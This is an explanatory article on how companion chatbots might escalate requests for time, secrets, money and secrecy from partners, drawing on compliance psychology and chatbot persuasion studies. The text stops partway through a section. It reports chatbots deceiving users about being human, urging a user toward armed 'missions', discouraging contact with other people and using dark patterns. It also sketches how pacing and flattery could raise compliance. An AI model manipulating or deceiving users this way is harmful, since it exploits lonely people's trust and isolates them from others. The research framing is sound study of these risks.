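# Incremental commitment in companion chatbots: growing requests, memory, persona and design limits

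## What would a sequence of growing requests from a companion chatbot look like?

A companion chatbot is a chatbot built or used for a continuing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance. The user writes or speaks to a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce fitting replies), and the exchange continues for weeks or months with what appears to be one character. The character keeps its name, manner and apparent relationship to the user, which is called persona continuity. It often also has session memory, which is stored information about the user that it can draw on in later conversations. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) names Replika, Character.AI, Candy.AI and Nomi.AI as apps built for relationships, and contrasts them with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, general assistants that some people use for company although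 their makers designed them for other things.

Continuity lets a chatbot ask for things in stages. Its operator (the company or person that runs it and sets its goals and instructions) could have it start with something trivial and work up to requests for secrets, money, hours of attention or distance from other people. No single body of research establishes whether someone who agreed to the small requests would be more likely to agree to a large one. Partial evidence comes from psychology experiments on compliance, research on why people stay in relationships, studies of controlling partners, and trials and audits of the chatbots themselves.

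### Who uses them

Estimates of use vary widely with how the question is worded. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. A Pew Research Center chart from the same survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), put the share who used them for companionship at 4%. Three months later, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) put "AI companion users" at 27% of American adults online. This included anyone who had used a language model in the past six months to share thoughts, get advice on personal matters or amuse themselves. Only a fifth of this group (about 5% of adults online) had turned to AI when lonely, and 31% (about 8% of adults online) considered their chatbot a friend. These smaller figures are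 a better guide to how many people have something like a relationship with a chatbot.

British figures show the same spread. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 20.2% of 2,002 adults had tried an AI companion at least once. Nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice, while 44% of them, roughly 9% of the whole sample, used one at least weekly. Even that 9% is probably higher than in the general population, because 92.7% of these online panellists had used a language model, against 58% in an Ipsos study for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. Use is more common among young people. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that a third of respondents used AI as a companion in a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. These users were lonelier than the rest,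 though Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness or the chatbot came first.

Most companionship with AI happens outside dedicated companion apps. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2025 survey of 2,028 UK adults. A third had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68% had used general-purpose AI and 5% had used a product designed for companionship. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) covers 467 American and British adults who talk with AI socially. Three quarters named a general-purpose model as their companion and a fifth named a dedicated app. On average, they spent about five and a half hours a week with their AI companion.

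A definition based only on design would therefore miss most of the people concerned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses such a definition, describing chatbots "designed to engage emotionally with users". The distinction still matters because the operator of a companion app supplies the character and sells the relationship, whereas the user of a general assistant often creates the character. In the American companion survey, 19% had named their chatbot and 28% had given it instructions on how to treat them. Users may not need to do much to see a chatbot as a companion. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 people who already used companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, their view of it was converging on their view of their own companion. They were already used to seeing chatbots this way, so the result is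 weak evidence about newcomers.

### What can grow

A request here means any message that invites the user to do something. A message can be a request without being phrased as a question, and without the chatbot or anyone else wanting the user to comply.

Growing commitment is easiest to observe in the time a user spends. Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* about chatbot romances that began when they were 18 to 25. One woman went from talking with her chatbot for around two hours to talking with it from waking until she fell asleep. Another texted her companion in bed every night, and gave up video games and calls with friends to do it.

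Users' disclosures can deepen in the same gradual way. In the American companion survey, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people. Human friends also confide more as they grow closer, so a user who tells a chatbot more in the third month than in the first week may only be getting acquainted with it in the ordinary way. Requests for money look different because they usually include a price for a subscription, a better model or a paid feature.

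The next step is secrecy. In *Secret Soulmates*, Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) surveyed young American adults who were dating, engaged or married, and 15% of them regularly talked with a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. Of those users, 30% said their human partner knew nothing about it, and 69% said it mattered to them that their partner not learn the full extent of it. A further step is distance from other people, which users apparently seldom notice a chatbot encouraging. In the American companion survey, 6% said their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking with others, while 27% said it at times wanted to keep them talking.

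The last kind of request is for the user to do something offline. RNZ (2025) reported that a man called Bue had been chatting romantically on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a persona created by Meta. The chatbot assured him that it was a real woman and gave him an address to visit. He fell while hurrying to catch the train and injured his head and neck.

The transcript of Bue's chat contains an explicit invitation, but most of the other accounts contain nothing so definite. The woman who stopped calling her friends does not describe her companion telling her to, and people who hide a chatbot from a partner may have their own reasons. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants lied to his friends because they were strongly against AI, and another thought people would call him crazy. A person can give much more over time without the chatbot asking for more, and a study that measures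 only what the person gives cannot distinguish this from a response to growing requests.

### Where the growth comes from

When the requests themselves do grow, the cause may lie with the operator, with the model or with the user.

Operators have commercial reasons to want longer visits and paid upgrades. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five widely used companion apps, found game-like features and substantial use of dark patterns (interface designs that steer people into choices against their own interest). A reward for visiting every day is a request for time, and that request can grow from week to week even if the conversation itself is harmless.

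A model can also learn to seek relationships with users without anyone instructing it to. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on people's approval of brief exchanges, then release them to users who talk to them for months. If people approve of warmth, training produces more of it. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning displays of personality, feeling and personal interest that invite a bond. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. This is a clear trend in the models' manner, but it does not show that any of them asks for more as a relationship goes on.

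Often the user leads the escalation. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study told the chatbot what kind of conversation they would have, and it agreed. A woman decided to tell her companion that she was pregnant, and they then role-played prenatal check-ups and shopping for baby clothes. A log of that romance would show commitment rising steeply at the user's initiative. In a more mixed case, another participant's chatbot told her that, if it had a body, it would build a financial foundation for their future. This was a kind of escalation, but within a romance she had chosen.

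The distinction is central to a lawsuit against Google. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Gemini in August 2025 for things like shopping advice and travel. The Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* (2026) gives his father's account of the following weeks. Gavalas started using voice mode, and a day later Google introduced memory of past conversations. Two days after that he upgraded, and he was soon paying $250 a month. The chatbot then spoke to him as if it were his wife, told him that his father was a foreign intelligence asset, and sent him on armed "missions" near Miami airport. Gavalas died by suicide on 2 October.

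The family claims that he had "never requested or initiated" the persona, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). Google called the conversation fantasy role-playing and said that Gemini had told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Neither account has been established, and because the complaint does not include full transcripts, an outsider cannot tell who introduced each step.

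Researchers with access to the system could more easily tell where the growing requests come from. They could run the same model without the operator's instructions to see whether the requests still grow. They could also script a user who never mentions romance, money or secrecy to see whether the chatbot brings them up.

### Five requests in five weeks

The following case is invented. Daniel lives with his girlfriend and has a companion chatbot called June. He agrees to everything it asks.

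| Week | What the chatbot asks of Daniel | Rough cost to him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send a goodnight message every evening | Two minutes a night |
| 2 | Stay for half an hour each night to talk over the day | Three and a half hours a week |
| 3 | Share something he has never told anyone | No time to speak of, but he cannot take it back, and the operator may now hold a record of it |
| 4 | Pay for a plan with longer memory, so that June keeps what he shared | $20 a month, or $240 a year |
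| 5 | Keep the relationship from his girlfriend | No minutes or dollars; her trust, if she finds out, and her opinion of the other four arrangements |

Whether these requests grow is partly a matter of judgment, because minutes, dollars and secrets have no common unit. An experimenter would first have to rank the requests, perhaps by asking people who had never met June how much they would mind each one on its own. I would expect them to mind the goodnight message least and the secret from the girlfriend most, but someone with little money might well mind the subscription most.

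The requests also depend on one another in a way that has little to do with habit or pressure. Longer memory is worth more to Daniel in week four because of what he said in week three, so paying for it could be sensible. But the request in week five offers him nothing, and it removes the person best placed to notice the other four requests.

### The history effect

Suppose that Daniel agrees in week five. Did the first four weeks have anything to do with it? Call the large request at the end, the one whose acceptance is to be measured, the target request. The history effect is the difference between two probabilities of accepting it:

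**History effect = P(accept | earlier agreements) − P(accept | none)**

If 30% of people agree to keep the secret after four earlier agreements, and 10% of comparable people agree without them, the effect of the earlier agreements is 20 percentage points. If 30% agree either way, the effect is zero, even if the sequence looks sinister. The effect can also be negative, since someone who has already given a lot may feel they have done enough.

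A rising series of requests shows how often people accept a request after agreeing to earlier ones, but not how often they would accept it without the build-up. The people who reach the fifth request are also a selected group, because they have already agreed to four. Suppose half of all users are easygoing and have an 80% chance of accepting any request, the other half are wary and have a 20% chance, and earlier answers have no influence on later ones. The chance of agreeing four times in a row is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, for an easygoing user and 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, for a wary one. More than 99% of those who agree four times are therefore easygoing, and about 80% of the group will accept the fifth request. If everyone received that request without any build-up, 50% would accept. The 30-point gap in this example comes entirely from selection.

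The solution is to assign people at random to either the whole sequence or the target request alone, then count everyone in each group, including those who refused along the way. In the example, the agreement rate is then 50% in both groups. Daniel may also like or trust June more after five weeks even if his earlier agreements had no effect. A fair comparison group would therefore chat with the same character for the same five weeks and receive only the target request, at the end. Chen and Hiniker's interviews have no such group, so they can show that involvement grew but not why.

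### Four claims to test

The worry about Daniel rests on four separate claims, any of which could fail while the others hold.

1. Small agreements make later, larger ones more likely. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, and it amounts to a positive history effect. The claim fails if people who meet the large request without any build-up accept it just as often.

2. Investment holds people in place. By the end of week five Daniel has put in some fourteen hours of evening talk, a secret and a month's subscription, and he may stay because of them. He may equally stay because he enjoys the talks or has nobody else to talk to. Of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants, seven broke up with their companion and five of those went back; the returners who explained themselves spoke of loneliness and of having no one to share things with.

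3. Memory and a stable persona strengthen both effects. A chatbot that can bring up last month's promise in the voice that first asked for it might get more agreement than one that starts afresh each evening. To find out, researchers would have to vary memory and persona while holding the requests constant.

4. Real products behave this way. An effect could turn up reliably in experiments although no company's chatbot ever asks for things in a rising order. The reverse is possible too: an app could press its users for time and money from the first day, and do them harm, without any help from what they had agreed to before.

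## Does agreeing to a small request make people agree to a larger one?

On average, agreeing to a small request makes people slightly more likely to agree to a larger one. Psychologists have studied this foot-in-the-door effect since the 1960s, mostly by having strangers ask for help with a survey or a good cause. The size of the effect depends heavily on who makes the second request and how soon. Under some conditions, people who have just agreed to one request become less likely to agree to another.

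### The original experiments

*Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) reported two experiments in Palo Alto, California. In the first, a man who claimed to represent a consumer group telephoned housewives and asked a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later he called again and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house, going through the cupboards to classify the family's household products. Of the women who had answered the soap questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who received only the second call, a difference of 31 percentage points.

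In one of two further groups, women agreed to answer the soap questions but the caller never asked any, and 33% later accepted the visit. In the other, women only heard about the consumer group during the first call, and 28% accepted. Doing the small favour therefore seems to have mattered more than promising it or knowing the caller. But each group had only 36 women, so chance could easily account for the differences among the three lower figures.

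In the second experiment, someone went door to door asking residents either to display a small sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later, a different person asked them, along with residents who had not been contacted before, to put a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. Only 17% of those who had not been contacted before agreed, compared with 56% of those who had received a small request. Agreement was highest (76%) when both requests were for a safe-driving sign. But 47% of the people first asked to sign a petition about California's beauty also agreed, although the cause, the action and the person asking had all changed. Freedman and Fraser suggested that these people had begun to see themselves as the kind of people who do such things.

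If that result held generally, Daniel's goodnight messages to June could make him more willing to do something unrelated, such as pay for a subscription.

### Later results were smaller

Later studies have found a much smaller effect than the soap experiment did. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), found a correlation of r = .17 between receiving a small request first and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. Other meta-analyses from the 1980s found averages as low as about .09. The correlation in the soap experiment was about .32. When roughly half of people agree, correlations of .17 and .09 correspond to gains of about 17 and 9 percentage points.

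Repeating the original procedure has given mixed results. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. People had also become less willing to comply in general. A small effect can still produce a non-significant result, so these findings fit the modest averages of the meta-analyses better than the rates in the original study.

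In the 1984 meta-analysis, the technique also worked only when the requests were prosocial, meaning they served a charity or some other public good. This seriously limits any comparison with companion chatbots. None of June's five requests helps a good cause, and one is a sales pitch. Daniel might still feel that he is doing June a kindness by staying for half an hour, especially if June says it misses him. Experiments about road safety and consumer surveys cannot settle whether a favour to a fictional character would count as prosocial.

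### Who asks, and how soon

Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, sorted the published experiments by who made the second request and when, then added up the participants in each category.

| Second request comes from | Agreed without an earlier request | Agreed after a small request | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, at once | 28% | 34% | 6 points | 1.3 |
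| The same person, two days or more later | 31% | 38% | 7 points | 1.4 |
| A different person, after a delay | 31% | 43% | 12 points | 1.7 |
| Someone asking further questions on the same topic | 28% | 53% | 25 points | 2.9 |

The odds ratios here differ from Burger's because the figures he calls odds ratios are ratios of percentages. The odds of agreeing are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of refusing. A 28% chance gives odds of 0.39 and a 53% chance gives odds of 1.13, so the odds ratio is 2.9. Dividing 53% by 28% gives 1.9.

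The average in the first row is small, but the studies' results were split. In half of them, people who had just agreed to a request were less likely to agree to the same person's next request than people who had received no earlier request.

All four rows are rough estimates. Adding up participants from different experiments can create a difference that none of the experiments found. Suppose 60% of people agree to an easy request and 10% to a hard one, whether or not they received an earlier request. One experiment makes the easy request to 80 people who received an earlier request and 20 who didn't, and another makes the hard request to 20 who did and 80 who didn't. The combined rates are then 50% with an earlier request and 20% without. Burger also relied on published studies, and experiments that find no effect are harder to publish. Both problems matter most in the first two rows, where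 the differences are smallest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 31% to 38%, an experimenter would need about 720 people in each group.

Selection can also inflate the figures if an experimenter leaves out the people who refuse the first request. If a fifth of participants refuse it, and none of them would have accepted the larger request, a true acceptance rate of 31% becomes 39% among those who remain. This increase is as large as the one in the second row.

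In Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger's *When Manipulation Backfires* (1999), four groups of people agreed to a small request and then received a larger one, either immediately or two days later, and from either the same person or someone else. A control group received only the larger request, and 27% of them agreed. Agreement was 7% when the same person asked again immediately, but 62.5% when that person waited two days. When someone else made the larger request, agreement was higher than in the control group, with or without the delay.

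The 62.5% is probably too high as a general estimate, since Burger's pooled figure for similar cases is 38%. Selection may also account for some of it. Selection cannot explain the 7%, because people who agree to a first request should, if anything, be more willing than average to agree to a second. Something about being asked again right away by the same person seems to have put them off.

A companion chatbot that makes a new request each day resembles the same person asking again after a delay, though the overnight gap is shorter than the two days or more in Burger's category. Several requests within one conversation are closer to the same person asking again immediately, which often backfires. On this evidence, June would do better to spread its requests over five weeks than to make them in one evening, and session memory would let it continue from its earlier requests.

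Intimate questioning looks more like the last row of the table. A survey respondent who has answered eight questions finds it natural to answer a ninth, and someone telling a companion about a bad childhood might feel the same about another question. If the comparison holds, requests for disclosure are the most likely to grow this way. However, extra survey questions mostly just take time, whereas more questions about childhood can lead Daniel to say things he later regrets.

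The third row doesn't fit well with the idea that a stable character gives the operator an advantage, because after a delay, a new requester got somewhat more agreement than the old one. But a companion app can have more than one requester. June might ask for the secret, while the request for $20 might appear on a payment screen with the company's logo. Daniel could easily think these requests came from two different parties.

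### Why an earlier yes might matter

Burger attributes such uneven results to several psychological processes that a first request sets off, some of which raise agreement while others lower it. He lists six: self-perception, reactance, conformity, consistency, attribution and commitment.

Freedman and Fraser thought the effect came from self-perception, the process by which people work out what they are like partly by observing what they do. A woman who answers a stranger's questions may conclude that she is helpful, and so agree when someone asks for more. A requester can encourage this conclusion by stating it. In the experiments Burger reviewed, telling people after the first request that they were helpful tended to strengthen the effect. A chatbot can easily do the same; June, for example, could tell Daniel every night that he is the kind of person who never lets anyone down.

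Paying someone for a small favour should make the technique less effective because of attribution, which is how people explain behaviour, including their own. Someone who was paid can put the favour down to the money and learn nothing about their own character. The 1984 meta-analysis found that the technique's success did depend on whether the first request came with an incentive. If an app gives points for daily visits, those visits may therefore do less to make users agree to later requests.

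If people learn about themselves from agreeing, they should also learn from refusing. *To comply or not comply*, a 1975 field experiment, tested this by telephone. Callers asked 30 people to answer eight survey questions, a request almost anyone would accept, and asked 32 others to answer 50, which almost anyone would refuse. A different organisation then asked both groups to answer 30 questions. Those who had accepted the easy request agreed more often than people who had received no earlier request, and those who had refused the hard one agreed less often.

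Yet a refusal can also help the requester. In the "door-in-the-face" technique, someone asks for a great deal, accepts the refusal and then asks for less. *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes a repetition of the classic experiment with 410 people on a university campus in Cologne, which produced almost the same pattern as the original 45 years earlier. The usual explanation is that people treat the smaller request as a concession and feel they owe one in return. That makes sense when the same person makes both requests, but not when the second comes from an unconnected organisation. A companion chatbot's requests therefore do not have to grow to be effective; June could ask for the whole evening and, if refused, settle for half an hour.

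There are good reasons to doubt that self-perception explains the whole effect. Dolinski (2009) points out that people receive several requests in an ordinary day. Someone in the control group has probably already held a door or given directions that day, so it is hard to see why one more small favour should change anyone's view of themselves for days. The 1984 meta-analysis did not find a stronger effect when the first request took more effort, which would have been another sign of self-perception. Gamian-Wilk, in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, is more favourable to the theory, but presents evidence that "foot-in-the-door" covers two techniques with separate mechanisms.

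The best support for self-perception comes from differences between people. Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, asked some students to sign a letter to the president in favour of aid for the homeless. A few days later, a caller asked these students, and others who had not received the letter, to help with a food drive. Students with a clear and stable idea of who they were agreed more often if they had signed, while those without one agreed less often. A second study with a different charity found the same pattern.

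*When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (Guadagno, Asher and colleagues, 2001) describes earlier work in which the foot-in-the-door effect was stronger in people with a strong preference for consistency, the wish to behave in line with one's earlier behaviour. It also describes work in which people resisted when the second request came too soon after the first. This resistance is an example of reactance, the urge to push back when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom. Reactance is the most likely reason why only 7% of people agreed when the same requester came straight back, since a second request at that moment makes the first look like a set-up.

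Conformity means following what other people do. A first request can indicate what others do, and someone who learns that most people refuse has a reason to refuse next time. An operator could easily supply such information, for example by having the chatbot mention how many users have upgraded. The remaining process, commitment, means feeling bound to a course of action after agreeing to it. It would help explain why people who have started answering questions tend to keep answering them.

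### When the price rises after the agreement

Commitment is easier to see in a related technique called the low-ball. The requester gets someone to agree to something, then makes the terms worse before the person has gone through with it. For example, a car dealer might agree on a price with a customer and then claim that the car costs $500 more. The low-ball makes the same favour more demanding, whereas a foot-in-the-door sequence introduces another favour after the person has completed the first.

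Burger and Caputo (2015), in *The low-ball compliance procedure*, combined 19 published comparisons. Of the people who first agreed to a request on easier terms, 53.7% still agreed when the terms got worse, compared with 32.6% of those who heard the worse terms from the start (odds ratio 2.41). These rates come from adding up participants across studies, so one extreme study could have skewed them. In that study, 75% agreed in the low-ball groups and 4% in a much smaller control group. Excluding it gives rates of 52% and 33%, so the result does not depend on that study. The low-ball effect seems clearly larger than the typical foot-in-the-door effect.

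The effect also seems to depend on the requester staying the same. In two experiments that Burger and Caputo describe, it shrank or vanished when a different person announced the higher price. They take this as evidence that people feel bound to the person they promised as well as to the action, but add that people may just be embarrassed to back out in front of someone who heard them agree. A stable persona would therefore help a chatbot get a price rise accepted, even if a new requester does slightly better with new favours. Suppose Daniel tells June that he will pay $20 a month so it can remember his secret, and June then explains that the plan with enough memory is $25. To back out, he would have to break a promise to a character he likes, whereas he could just close an ordinary checkout page.

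The size of the increase matters a lot. In one experiment on donations to the American Cancer Society, everyone was eventually asked for a total of $2. Of those asked for $2 at the outset, 26.3% gave it, compared with 40.5% of those first asked for $1.50, 18.9% of those first asked for $1, and 10.8% of those first asked for 50 cents. Across five comparisons in which the request grew by at least half, Burger and Caputo found 27.6% agreement after a low-ball and 35.5% without one. The difference was not statistically significant, but the results showed no sign that low-balling increased agreement.

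By that standard, June's requests grow too quickly. Between the first week and the second, the time it asks of Daniel rises from two minutes a night to thirty, a fifteenfold increase. An operator could instead raise the time by a third at each step and reach half an hour in ten steps. A canvasser rarely gets to make ten requests of the same person, but a companion chatbot that talks to someone every day can make that many within two weeks.

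### Does a free choice change people's minds?

Another well-known explanation for sticking with an earlier decision is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's own behaviour. Someone who freely does something they disapprove of can reduce the discomfort by disapproving of it less. On this account, if Daniel freely agrees to hide June from his girlfriend, he may come to think there is nothing wrong with doing so.

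In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested the classic version of this idea with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories. In most laboratories, two groups wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees. The experimenter reminded one of these groups that they were free to refuse and simply told the other to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the university to look into. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts that students who freely argued for higher fees will shift the most toward supporting them.

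Students who were free to refuse did not end up more supportive of higher fees than those who followed instructions. On a nine-point scale of support, the free group averaged 2.60 and the instructed group 2.66, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Students who wrote about other topics averaged 2.14, or 0.26 standard deviations below the free group. Writing arguments for higher fees therefore shifted opinion slightly, whether or not the writers felt free. The writers also felt more conflicted than the students who wrote about other topics. But within the free group, the students who felt most uncomfortable ended up less favourable to higher fees, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that discomfort drives the change.

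Critics replied that the students who followed instructions still felt fairly free. These students rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 out of 9, against 6.50 in the group that heard the reminder. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, accept that this is a reason for caution. But they also found nine earlier studies in which the equivalent group felt even freer, and researchers still took those results as support for the theory. Most earlier experiments of this type had about 25 people per group or fewer, and the one the replication was modeled on had ten per group.

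The failed replication weakens the claim that agreeing freely changes people's minds more than agreeing on instruction. As Sleegers and colleagues stress, it does not refute dissonance theory, because it tests only one of the theory's standard methods. It bears even less directly on the foot-in-the-door effect, since none of the students received a second, larger request. Burger and Caputo report that the low-ball technique works only when people choose freely at the start. Both findings could be correct, because the low-ball experiments measured what people agreed to do, while the replication measured what they thought afterwards.

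The small shift that the researchers found in the replication may matter more for a companion chatbot than the one they failed to find. Vaidis and colleagues say the students may have persuaded themselves while thinking up reasons. A chatbot that invited Daniel to write down why their relationship was good for him would be giving him a similar exercise. The students' shift was less than half a point on a nine-point scale, and it was measured immediately after the writing, so it may not have lasted.

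### Do the steps add up?

Nearly all of these experiments have two steps, while Daniel's story has five. A few researchers, beginning with Goldman, Creason and McCall in 1981, have made two small requests before the larger one, and their results suggest that the second small request can add to the effect of the first. Even these experiments involve far fewer requests than months of daily ones.

The chance of agreement to a later request depends on whether the effects of earlier agreements accumulate. In Burger's figures for the same person asking after a delay, 31% agree without an earlier request and 38% agree after one, an odds ratio of about 1.36. If only the first agreement counts, the chance of agreeing to the fifth request is still 38%. If each of the four earlier agreements multiplies the odds by 1.36, the chance rises to about 61%. Existing experiments do not show which is closer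 to the truth. The effect could also fade as the novelty wears off, or reverse once the person being asked notices the pattern.

A long sequence also gives people more opportunities to drop out. If 80% of those asked accept each of the four smaller requests and a refusal ends the sequence, only 41% of people reach the fifth. Even if 61% of them accept it, that is only 25% of the original group, fewer than the 31% who would have accepted if asked outright. The sequence does better if the dropouts are mostly people who would have refused the last request anyway, or if the requester can ask again the day after a refusal, as a companion chatbot can.

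Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment is the most famous example of small steps leading people to do something terrible. Forty men believed they were giving electric shocks to another participant, who was really an actor, whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks rose from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. An experimenter in the room told the men to continue if they hesitated, and 26 of them continued to 450 volts. Each step was barely worse than the one before, so a man who had just given 300 volts had no obvious reason to object to 315.

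Milgram's experiment could not measure the effect of the gradual build-up, however strong it looks, because no comparison group was told to give 450 volts from the start. The session also took less than an hour. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, when the actor began pounding on the wall, and all 14 men who refused to go on did so between 300 and 375 volts. They seem to have stopped more because of a clear sign that something was wrong than because of the size of the next step.

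In a later variation, Milgram let the participants choose the level of each shock themselves. They had the same 30 switches and could have climbed just as gradually, but only one of the 40 went to the top, and nearly all stayed at the low end. Small steps made it easy to continue, but few people kept raising the shock without an experimenter telling them to.

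## Does this work when the one asking is a chatbot?

In an early experiment, a simple chatbot got more people to agree to a questionnaire by first asking them for a star rating. Newer language models are much more persuasive and can get people to sign petitions or give money within ten minutes. But no experiment has measured how earlier sessions with a companion chatbot affect people's responses to later requests, so nobody knows how much more persuasive these models would be if they built up their requests over several weeks.

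### A bank's chatbot asks for feedback

Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020), in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, had 153 German adults ask an online bank's chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. The chatbot interpreted what they typed and answered from a prepared script. It then made the target request, asking them to fill out a five-to-seven-minute questionnaire. Before that, it made a small request to some participants, asking them to rate the chat from one to five stars.

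The researchers also varied how humanlike the chatbot seemed. In one version it called itself Alex, spoke in the first person, asked how the user was and responded sympathetically to the answer. The other version left all this out.

| Chatbot | Agreed without a small request | Agreed after the star rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 77% | 14 points |
| Humanlike | 84% | 95% | 11 points |

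The humanlike manner made more difference than the small request did. Adam and colleagues attribute this to social presence, the sense of being in contact with another person. People rated the humanlike version about 1.3 points higher for social presence on a seven-point scale, and those who gave higher ratings agreed to the target request more often. Once the analysis controlled for social presence, the humanlike manner had no significant effect of its own. But people gave these ratings after answering the target request, and agreeing to it may have led them to remember the chat as warmer than it was.

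The researchers expected the foot-in-the-door effect to be stronger among people who felt more social presence, but found no evidence of this. If the same is true of companion chatbots, June's warmth would make Daniel more likely to accept any request, but it wouldn't strengthen the effect of his earlier agreements. However, the experiment was small and nearly everyone in one group agreed, so it could easily have missed such a difference.

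The foot-in-the-door effect is less certain than the table suggests, because Adam and colleagues excluded 22 people who refused to give a star rating. If the groups started out about equal in size, counting those 22 as refusals would lower agreement after the small request from roughly 86% to 65%, below the 74% among people who received only the target request. Some of the 22 would probably have agreed to the questionnaire, but about eight would have had to agree for the two rates to be equal.

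The experiment also provides little evidence about a sequence of requests lasting weeks. Both requests came in one sitting and concerned the same topic, a combination that already worked well for human requesters in Burger's review. Agreeing also took little effort, since the researchers counted a click on "yes" as agreement and the chat ended there whatever people chose.

### Asking again for personal data

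June's third request, for a secret, has a closer parallel in research on privacy. Fleming, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Tell me more, tell me more*, had 27 people answer 67 questions about themselves, ranging from their height to their sexual fantasies. A few days later, they went through the list from the least to the most intrusive question and chose how far down it they would sell their answers for publication on a website. Each answer they sold improved their chance of winning £5. Later in the same session they chose again, for two more weeks of publication and another possible £5. The average number of answers they would sell rose from 38.7 to 43.0. The researchers never published any of the answers.

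In a second study, 132 students made a similar choice about a hypothetical sale, twice within one short survey. The average rose from 25.3 items to 27.8. Their concern about privacy barely changed, moving from 85.4 to 86.2 on a scale from 15 to 105, a difference that could be due to chance. Fleming and colleagues suggest that repeated requests may help explain why people say they worry about privacy and then give their data away. If so, Daniel could tell June more and more while remaining just as worried about privacy.

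These results are only loosely comparable to a growing series of requests from a chatbot. People filled in forms on a screen, and the second request was essentially the same as the first. Nobody received only the later request, so people may have sold more because they had become familiar with the list. In the larger study, 104 of the 132 students did not change their answer. Eighteen sold more, by an average of 24 items, and ten sold less, so the higher average reflects large changes by a few people.

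### Petitions and donations

Language models can now attempt something closer to the foot-in-the-door technique within a single conversation. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), nearly 10,000 British adults each had a short chat with one of four models. The model discussed a neutral topic with a control group and tried to get everyone else to sign a real petition, on a subject such as child poverty or asylum seekers' right to work. People counted as having signed only if they submitted their name and email address on a separate page.

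The researchers gave the models eight strategies. One, "commitment escalation", led people from agreeing with a general value to stating an intention and then making an explicit pledge. It raised the share who signed by 20.6 percentage points over the control group. All the strategies worked, with gains ranging from 16.2 points for facts about the issue to 23.7 points for a mixture of everything. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised the share by 21.2 points. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from having a persuasive conversation at all, and escalation had no clear advantage over other approaches. No group had the same conversation without the escalation, so the experiment cannot isolate what the earlier agreements contributed.

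Models can also persuade people to give money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children. Each of the 2,888 participants had a text conversation, typically about ten minutes long, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Those in the two fundraising groups did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with a control group that chatted about something else.

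This is strong evidence that a chatbot can get a small sum from a stranger without building up to it, so a companion app may not need a five-week sequence to sell a subscription. But giving part of an unexpected £1 to a children's charity is much easier than paying June $240 a year, and the researchers say that larger or recurring donations might give different results.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. They could no longer detect any effect of the original conversation. If giving once made people noticeably more willing to give again, those who had talked to the AI should have given more this time too. This is a weak test, because the share of people who gave anything the first time was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. The second request also came in a survey with no new conversation,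 whereas a companion chatbot would ask again itself, and much sooner.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The longest of these experiments gives the most reason to doubt that small influences add up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, and their trust in it rose slightly. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups for another eight weeks and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

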